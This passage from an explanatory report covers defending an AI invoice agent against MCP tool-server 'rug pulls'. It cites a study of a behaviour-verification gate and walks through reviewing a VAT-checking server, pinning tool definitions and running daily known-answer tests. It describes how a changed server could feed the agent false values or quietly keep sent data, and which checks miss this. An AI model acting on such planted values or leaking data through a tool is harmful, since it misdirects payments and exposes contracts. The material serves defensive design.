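Experimental evidence supports one kind of automatic check. *ProbeID* (2026) tested a gate that verifies whether a tool still behaves like the one the company approved. In a simulated rug pull, agents worked on 16 tasks with and without the gate. A call counted as corrupted if the agent received a value that the original server would not have returned. There were 93 corrupted calls (6.3 per cent) without the gate and 20 (1.7 per cent) with it.

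This reduction is useful, but the test covered only 16 simulated tasks, and some false values still reached the agent. Such checks can also raise false alarms. In a separate part of the study, 10 tools appeared to have changed after 69 days, but the researchers excluded three from the count. One of the three lists the folders a server may open, and its answer had changed because of the computer used for the measurement. A company that blocked its invoice agent after every such difference would soon face pressure to switch the gate off.

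### The invoice agent gets a new tool server

In September, the company connects the invoice agent to an outside provider's MCP server that checks VAT numbers, which identify businesses for tax purposes. One of the server's tools takes a VAT number and returns the registered business name, and the other takes a whole invoice and looks for errors. The developer plans to enable both. The automatic comparison reports that neither is on the approved list, which triggers a partial review.

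The reviewers begin with the earlier fixes:

- **F1 still holds for account numbers.** A false reply from the new server can't redirect a payment, but it could still persuade the agent to pay an invoice that the company does not owe.
- **F2 limits a new leak.** Data can now leave through the server as well as by email, but a misled agent could send the provider only one supplier's contract.
- **F3 needs a decision.** The memory rules require a link to a source email, and a business name from the server has none. The simplest answer is not to save it.
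- **F4 needs another trial.** If the approval screen now says "VAT number verified", staff may check the rest less carefully, although a valid VAT number doesn't prove that an invoice is genuine.

The reviewers approve the first tool and reject the second, which would send complete invoices to the provider for little benefit. Ordinary code lets the agent send only text formatted as a VAT number, so the agent can't send a contract this way. The team records the new destination and saves a copy of the approved tool definition.

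If the provider rewrites the tool's description in November, the comparison detects the change and the software blocks the tool. The agent can keep reading invoices while staff check VAT numbers themselves. The comparison would not detect new code behind an unchanged description, so each morning the software also sends the tool a few VAT numbers whose correct results the company already knows. This test may reveal a server that returns false names, but not one that answers correctly and secretly keeps a copy of everything it receives. In that case, the design protects the company by limiting what the agent can send.

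The approval for the VAT tool expires in December, together with the approval for the whole agent. The 90-day period is a judgement, since no study supports it over 60 or 120 days. If nobody renews the approval, the agent loses access to the payment tool and goes back to preparing payments for staff to enter. Finance staff would notice the extra work on the first morning, which would give them a reason to ask for the review.
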